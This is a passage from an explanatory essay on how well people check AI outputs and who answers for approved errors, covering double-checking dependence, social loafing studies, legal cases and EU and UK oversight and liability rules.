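| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Each formula is a weighted average. Under high dependence, the second checker repeats the first checker's miss half the time and otherwise performs as he would alone. Even a second checker who never missed an error alone would pass half of the errors the first checker missed. Suppose training cuts the second checker's own miss rate from 10% to 2%. With independent checks, the share of errors that both miss falls from 1% to 0.2%, but under high dependence it falls only from 5.5% to 5.1%. Under high dependence, an employer would therefore prevent many more missed errors by hiding the first result from the second checker than by training him.

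The weights and the checkers' miss rates rest largely on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann did not document a basis for the weights and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have kept using them unchanged. Analysts can use the weights to see how much dependence could matter, but not to predict how many errors two particular clerks will miss.

Putting two people in separate rooms does not make their misses independent either. Suppose 90% of errors are easy, and each checker misses 2% of those. The other 10% are hard, perhaps because the scan is smudged, and each checker misses 82% of those. Each checker then misses 10% of all errors, and 6.8% get past both. That is worse than the handbook's figure for high dependence, even though neither checker has influenced the other. In this case, a cleaner copy of the document would help more than a third checker.

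### Less effort when others share the work

People also tend to put less effort into a task when they share it, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their jobs was to check an automatic system's diagnoses against the raw data. Some worked alone, while others believed that the person beside them was making the same checks and that only their joint performance counted.

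People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. Counting diagnoses checked by either partner, pairs reached 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people who each kept up the solo rate and chose their checks independently would have covered about 137. With only 36 participants, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest advantage for pairs.

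Pairs did better for about the first eight minutes. After that, people working alone gradually checked more and people with partners checked slightly less, so most of the pairs' advantage disappeared. The automatic system never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many failures they missed.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which people who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, a pair found no more failures than one person did. But when people sharing the task expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment, they did about as well as those working alone, and pairs then found more failures than one person.

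A second checker can still help when each person makes 25% less effort. If someone working alone would find 40% of errors, each member of the pair would find 30%, and together they would find 51% if their misses were independent. The pair would do no better than one person working alone only if that person would find about 89% of errors or more. People checking AI output have mostly found a much smaller share than that, so a second reviewer might help even if both made less effort.

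People usually sign off one after another, so the second can see how well the first checks. *Lean back or lean in* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemicals in turn. Second checkers who saw that the first made almost no mistakes checked less over time and missed more defects than people working alone.

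In the 2023 experiment, the researchers told one group of students that a robot arm had already inspected the circuit boards and marked the defects, though the robot had inspected nothing. Another group saw the same boards without marks. The marks were correct on the first 240 images, but five of the 24 defects in the last 80 images had no mark. The students who thought they were working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, and the students working alone found 4.2.

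The images were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image. They also sped up equally, from about 19 seconds per image at the start to about 11 near the end of the 90-minute task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students working with the robot looked at the defects without paying full attention to them.

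This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers left the last block of images out of their statistical tests of search effort, and that was the only block in which the robot missed any defects. Because those misses all came late, the experiment also can't show whether students became less attentive over time or were less attentive from the start. The difference in defects found is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.029 suggests, because the test statistic would give about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test. Cymek suggests in Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* that the loss of motivation is greater in long, routine shifts, but the experiment did not test this.

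### Three people and one payment

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022) reports that the bank instead paid off an $894 million loan not due until 2023.

According to the trial court's findings, one person entered the payment, another checked it and a third approved it. To keep the principal inside the bank, they had to enter an internal account in three fields. They filled in only one, and all three people believed that this was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank but did not give the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, they had no reason to stop when they saw the warning.

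All three people had the same wrong idea of how the screen worked, so reading it more carefully or working separately would probably not have helped. If the screen had shown the total about to leave the bank, they could have seen that it was more than 100 times the intended payment, even without understanding the fields. Someone who checked the entries against the software's instructions might also have found the error.

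Some lenders returned the money, while others kept about $500 million. The trial court let them keep it, but an appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022. The appeal was about who was entitled to the money, not how the bank had approved the payment.

### When one of the checkers is a machine

In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands that an automated check missed, or about 5%. The automated check alone blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and testers alone blocked 13.6%. Together they would have blocked 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the automated check alone.

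The commands that the automated check missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. Trust in the check can't explain the overlap, because the testers were answering ordinary prompts and the check evaluated the same commands separately. An employer that uses one model to extract figures and another to check them should likewise find out whether both misread the same scans.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared ways of assessing whether social science research could be reproduced. AI-assisted teams did better than AI-led teams, but no better than human-only teams. Judging reproducibility takes much more than comparing two amounts, so AI may still help with simpler checks.

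A machine's verdict can also affect how carefully people check. Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* that people may follow a system's recommendations without examining them, much as they loaf when a colleague shares the work. If so, it would be a mistake to tell the reviewer that a second model has already approved an output. A model that flags too much, like the most susceptible of the checkers that Chen and colleagues tested, could instead lead people to dismiss its warnings.

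### When a second check is worth its cost

Data from Norwegian breast screening suggest that a second reading can find a useful number of errors that the first missed. Early in a session, one radiologist flagged 4.0 cancers per thousand, and the other radiologist's largely independent reading added about 0.6, or about 15%.

More readings also mean more false alarms. Suppose two reviewers each flag 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of correct ones, work independently, and can each stop an output. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 20 errors, adding the second reviewer cuts missed errors from about three to fewer than one but raises false alarms from about 157 to 288. If the second reviewer sees only the outputs the first has flagged, false alarms are fewer, but the second can't catch errors the first missed.

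When errors are rare, checking every output a second time takes many hours for each error caught. In the earlier example of 60,000 invoices, clerks caught 14 of 40 out-by-ten errors, or 35%, and approved the other 26. A second clerk who caught the same share of those 26 would find about nine. At a minute per invoice, this would take 1,000 hours, or about 110 hours for each error caught. But if 20 of the 26 were among the 3,000 largest invoices, checking only those would take 50 hours and catch about seven errors, or one about every seven hours.

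Double entry would help keep the second check independent, as long as the second clerk sees neither the software's figure nor the first clerk's decision. Where people might misunderstand the screen, as at Citibank, the second person also needs a different way to check the result, such as the total leaving the account. Cymek's 2018 experiments suggest recording each person's errors separately and telling both people in advance that they will see their own results. If an employer can't arrange this, the time is probably better spent giving the first reviewer a clearer screen or fewer items.

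Independent checks also allow an estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose the two clerks find 24 of the same errors, the first alone finds another six and the second alone another four. If their misses are independent, the expected number that both missed is 6 × 4 / 24, or one. The true number will be higher if some errors are hard for everyone to spot. This calculation is useless for a primed check. A second clerk who repeats the first one's decisions finds nothing new, so the formula gives zero however many errors are left.

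## Laws and arguments on who answers for an approved error

When reviewers approve a wrong output, one person may have to explain the error, another may have to pay for the harm, and a regulator or employer may want to punish somebody. The usual candidates are the person who signed, the organisation that set up the review and the developer of the AI system, and each should bear some of these burdens more than others. For example, a clerk may be the best person to explain why he approved an invoice, even if his employer should bear the loss and the software company should redesign the screen.

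### The person who signed

In June 2023, in Mata v. Avianca, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer did the research, and the other signed the filing without reading the decisions. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Courts in several countries have since punished other lawyers for citing decisions invented by AI.

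The signer is often the last person who can stop an error, and knowing that they will answer for it gives them a reason to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) and found that people relied less on a faulty automated aid when they had to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. Cymek's experiments on social loafing support this too. If a clerk, a manager, a software company and an auditor all share responsibility for an invoice, each may assume that another has checked it.

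The New York lawyers' case is a weak precedent for punishing a reviewer who approves several hundred outputs in a day and misses one error in good faith. The lawyers had one document to check, and could easily have checked it by looking up the court decisions it cited. They could also have left the citations out. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the decisions after the other side and the court had failed to find them. He remarked that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

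### Knowledge, control and the moral crumple zone

Philosophers since Aristotle have mostly held that people deserve blame for an act only if they knew what they were doing and had control over it. Ignorance is no excuse if it is the person's own fault, so a clerk who didn't bother to open an invoice can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know the amount. He has a much better excuse if the software gave him no way to open it, or if he had only four seconds for each invoice.

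Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems often take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. The term compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technological system in the same way.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away, but the operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and had decided to keep the reactor running. News reports mostly blamed human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the system, but still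 wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explanations that leave out the designers, managers and regulators. A reviewer therefore can't escape all blame by pointing out that he was working with a machine, but anyone assigning blame has to find out how much control he really had.

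Another of her examples shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone. It also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. The driver was careless, but Uber should have expected such carelessness and could have made it less likely, so it would be wrong to blame only the driver or only Uber.

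### The organisation that set up the review

An employer decides how many outputs each reviewer gets, how long the shift lasts, how many people share the work and what happens to someone who falls behind. It also has the records that show whether one reviewer or all of them miss errors. The employer gains from quick approvals, so making it pay for approved errors gives it a reason to slow the reviews down.

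Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on such oversight. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask. He also argues that the policies do harm by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe to use and by shifting the blame from the leaders who bought it to the staff who operate it. Some of the policies call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it.

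Green's main example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system blamed the police for relying on the match, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers because they had put the system into use. The detective is more to blame if he or she knew the error rate, because a match from such a system is hardly evidence, but the chief is more to blame if nobody had told the detective.

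Green also criticises a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a computer's risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it can change some sentences, and it must be accurate enough for that use. An employer makes the same mistake when it calls its AI "only a suggestion" but sets a quota that reviewers can meet only by accepting most suggestions.

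Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the planned human checks work, instead of relying on oversight by individuals. The public would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. Much of his evidence comes from predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. A clerk comparing two printed amounts is much more likely to be right, so Green's pessimism about human checks applies less to that task. The demand for evidence still makes sense, because experiments have found that people checking data by eye miss many errors.

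Lawyers' employers are also under more scrutiny than they were in 2023. In June 2025, after two cases of false citations, the High Court in London said that managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent more of them.

If only the organisation answers for errors, a reviewer has less reason to be careful. Requiring a signature doesn't automatically restore that sense of responsibility, because, as Hallsworth writes, people feel less responsible when they think they can no longer influence the outcome. An employer could instead bear the cost of errors itself and still tell each reviewer how many planted errors they had missed, which would reveal careless work without holding one person responsible for a bad system.

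### The developer of the system

The developer decides whether the source appears beside the output, how a warning looks and what the reviewer must do before clicking "approve". One improvement can help reviewers at every customer, and the developer may hear from many customers about errors that each would take for isolated slips.

Mitchell and colleagues complain that the burden of oversight currently falls almost entirely on users. AI products carry warnings to double-check for mistakes but provide almost none of the tools users need to do so effectively. The person supervising an agent is usually also trying to use it for their own work.

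It makes more sense to hold a developer responsible for faults in the display, and for concealing how often its system is wrong, than for every approved error. The developer doesn't hire its customers' staff or set their quotas, and even a well-designed screen can't help much if the customer allows five seconds for each output. A developer that had to pay for every approved error might also add so many warnings that reviewers dismissed them all. Repeated errors by different people can help reveal faults in the display.

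### The risk of overriding a machine

Even a reviewer with a clear screen and enough time may have a reason not to object. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a hypothetical expert system that asks its user for data and then offers a solution, which the user can only accept or reject. The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine. But if the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for him, he may accept the solution whatever the circumstances. Or he may reject every solution, perhaps by finding grounds to call the machine unreliable.

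Woods called this a responsibility–authority double bind. He argued that it seldom arises with human specialists, because people who refer a problem to a specialist generally hand over both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the result. He wanted machines to give people evidence to help them decide, instead of a finished answer to accept or reject.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a radiologist who disagrees with AI takes a legal risk. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), they asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case. The radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, and the jurors had to decide whether he was liable. The table shows the share who sided with the patient, as given in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds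 an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What the jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it calls clear are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

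In the brain bleed case, disagreeing with a correct AI raised the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist by about 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong made no significant difference. Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably. In the cancer case, the effect was in the same direction but only six or seven points, which could easily be chance in groups of about 136 people.

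Bernstein thinks many people assume AI is always right, and that knowing its error rates corrects this. The rates are also relevant evidence. A radiologist has reason to doubt any one alarm if half of the AI's alarms are false. But if only one in a hundred scans that the AI calls "clear" is abnormal, a radiologist who agreed with it was relying on a tool that is usually right.

None of the five groups read about a radiologist who followed a false alarm, so the study can't show whether jurors would punish that mistake too. The mistake could be serious, because doctors withhold clot-dissolving drugs from stroke patients who may be bleeding. If half of the alarms are false, a radiologist who always agreed with them to avoid being sued would be wrong about half of the flagged patients.

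*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up that suggests a way to reduce the penalty. In both versions of another invented case, a radiologist rejected an AI's correct finding of a brain bleed, and the patient suffered the same brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 106 of 142 mock jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

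Woods doubted that forming one's own answer first would solve the double bind, but it may make disagreement easier to defend. An employer could keep a record of the first reading for this purpose. But the record wouldn't make the reading more accurate, and in this experiment the radiologist was wrong both times.

The participants in these studies answered questions about short written cases, while a real jury would hear expert witnesses and discuss the verdict. Opinions may also shift. Bernstein says in Penn State Health's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that people's views of AI and liability are changing quickly along with the technology.

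### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

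Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support, according to the text reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Hallsworth is therefore wrong that the Act leaves out the skills of these people, but right that it doesn't address how long they can stay attentive. Neither article limits hours or the number of outputs per reviewer, and neither imposes a duty on the individual reviewer as such.

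These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers will also have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

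Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that only providers have to enable awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Its causes include the system's design, but also the staff's motivation and how their organisation works, which the provider can't control. They also expect the duty to be difficult to enforce, because proving that bias led to a wrong decision usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions that isn't known.

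An error would be easier to prove with an invoice, because an invoice has a correct total. But showing that the clerk was wrong doesn't show that he trusted the software too much, since he might have misread the figure or not looked at it. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal, because the bias can persist after training and explicit instructions to check. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, which would at least give providers more specific guidance.

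The Act provides for fines but not for compensation. The European Commission had proposed separate rules on civil liability for AI but withdrew them in 2025, so who has to compensate the victim of an approved error depends mostly on national law.

### Data protection and product liability

EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Companies could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the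 score.

Under the ruling, the involvement of a human at a later stage doesn't automatically relieve the company that produced the score of its duties. The ruling doesn't settle how much weight a lender can give a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it, and it doesn't apply to outputs that aren't about people.

The UK replaced its version of the rule on 5 February 2026, when provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act allows more automated decisions than before, but people must still be able to challenge significant ones and have a human intervene. Like the policies in Green's survey, the Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, although ministers can add detail through regulations.

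Green reports that guidance from European data protection authorities and the UK regulator treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a warning sign. This is sensible if the algorithm is often wrong, but misleading if it is nearly always right. In the earlier example of 60,000 invoices with 40 out-by-ten errors, the approval rate would barely differ between a perfect reviewer (99.93%) and one who never looked at the amounts (100%).

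The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker must pay compensation for harm caused by a defect, even if the maker wasn't careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date. The maker remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party contributed to the harm. A patient injured by defective AI could therefore claim the full amount from its maker even if a doctor had approved the output, and the maker might then try to recover part of it from the hospital.

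Under the directive, only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a company that overpays an invoice can't use it to recover the money. A wrong output also doesn't prove that the system is defective. The legal test is whether the system was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a program that reads scans to find every tumour.

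### When a signature can fairly carry responsibility

If blame requires knowledge and control, a signature should count against a reviewer only when the job gave him both. This requires enough time, the right information, the competence to use it and the authority to refuse approval. The employer also needs to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch under those conditions to know whether the check works.

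The employer should work out how much time reviewers need by testing how fast they can go and still catch planted errors. Their current pace is a poor guide, because people tend to speed up over a session and may already be going too fast. Limits on workload help only if they leave enough time for each item.

Information includes the evidence for the output under review, such as the invoice or the account that a command would change, and what the employer and developer know about the system's typical mistakes. If they know that it often misplaces decimal points on faint scans and don't tell the reviewer, they share responsibility when he misses that mistake.

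A reviewer is competent if he could recognise the error when looking directly at it. This depends more on the kind of error than on his job title. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed far fewer hidden errors than advanced programmers did, so a beginner's signature on AI-written code is much weaker evidence that the code is correct, even if he spends hours reviewing it.

Woods argued that a reviewer's authority to refuse has to exist in practice. An employer can check for it by looking at what happened to the last few people who rejected an output. If the rejected items counted against their quota, or a manager approved the outputs anyway, the reviewers had little real authority.

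Two of these conditions, competence and authority, appear by name in Article 26. Article 14 partly covers information. Time might count as "necessary support", but this isn't explicit in the Act. Neither article mentions a measured detection rate.

An employer might object that reviewers will always find some condition it didn't fully meet. This is a real danger, so reviewers should also have a duty to speak up. A reviewer who knows he has no time to check, but signs without telling anyone, is giving a false assurance. If he has complained and his manager has told him to carry on, most of the responsibility passes to the manager. A small firm that can't measure detection rates can still ask someone to look over the outputs, but it shouldn't claim that the signature guarantees them.

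### One wrong amount among 300

Suppose an analyst signs off 300 AI-extracted invoice amounts in a shift and misses one error, approving a payment of 124,500 euros instead of 12,450. She had seven hours for the work, or 84 seconds per invoice. The screen showed the printed total above the extracted one, she knew how to read both, and she could send back any amount without penalty. When the employer planted errors, she and her colleagues caught 95% of them.

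The analyst should explain what happened and help correct it, but the error alone doesn't show that she wasn't checking. Suppose two analysts in every hundred approve everything unread and the other 98 catch 95% of errors. If each analyst reviews one output that contains an error, the two careless analysts miss two errors and the 98 careful ones miss about five. An analyst who has missed one error therefore has about a 71% chance of being careful. The employer should check the log and her results on planted errors before it considers discipline. It should also bear the loss, because it chose a process that it knew would let through one error in 20.

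The table shows what changes if one condition fails and the others still hold.

| Condition that fails | What happened | Who mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Other duties left her 50 minutes for all 300 amounts, or ten seconds each | The employer, unless she hid the fact that she wasn't checking |
| Information | The screen showed the extracted amount but not the invoice | The developer if the product couldn't show it; the employer if it had switched the feature off |
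| Competence | The invoice used a comma as the decimal mark, and nobody had trained her to read that format | The employer |
| Authority to refuse | She had doubts, but her manager had told staff to stop sending invoices back | The manager and the employer; she does too, to a lesser extent, if she could safely have reported it elsewhere |
| Measured detection rate | Nobody had ever tested how many errors the analysts catch | The employer, at least until a test shows that her colleagues would have caught it |

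The missing detection rate affects how much the employer can infer about the analyst from her error. Suppose a later test finds that the 98 careful analysts catch only 35% of errors, as the clerks did in the earlier example. They would miss about 64 errors for every two that the careless analysts miss, so the probability that she is careless would be about 3%. Her error would then be almost no evidence about her, but it would strongly suggest that the employer needs a better check.

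The rate also shows how often to expect such a payment. If one invoice in 1,500 has an out-by-ten error, she will see one about every five shifts. She will miss one about every 100 shifts if she catches 95% of them, and about every eight shifts if she catches 35%.

Measuring one analyst's catch rate takes a while. If the employer plants three errors a shift, it needs seven shifts to plant 20. Even if she catches 19 of those 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%. An employer with a dozen analysts can pool their results to judge the process within a day or two, but it should wait much longer before judging any one of them.

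Several conditions can also fail together. If the reviewer's quota allowed ten seconds per invoice and the source was in another window, the employer could blame the software and the developer could blame the quota, and both would be partly right. Testing the old screen with more time, and a better screen with the same quota, would show which change prevents more errors, and so who could most easily have prevented this one.

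None of the EU and UK rules described above would clearly decide her case. Invoice processing is not among the high-risk uses that the National Law Review lists, paying a company's bill is not normally a decision about a person, and the Product Liability Directive excludes the employer's financial loss. Contracts would determine whether the software company owes anything, and employment law would determine what the employer can demand from her. German labour courts, for example, generally make employees pay nothing for damage from slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence and usually all of it for gross negligence. Missing one decimal point while carefully checking 300 amounts would probably count as slight negligence, but approving all 300 without reading them might not.
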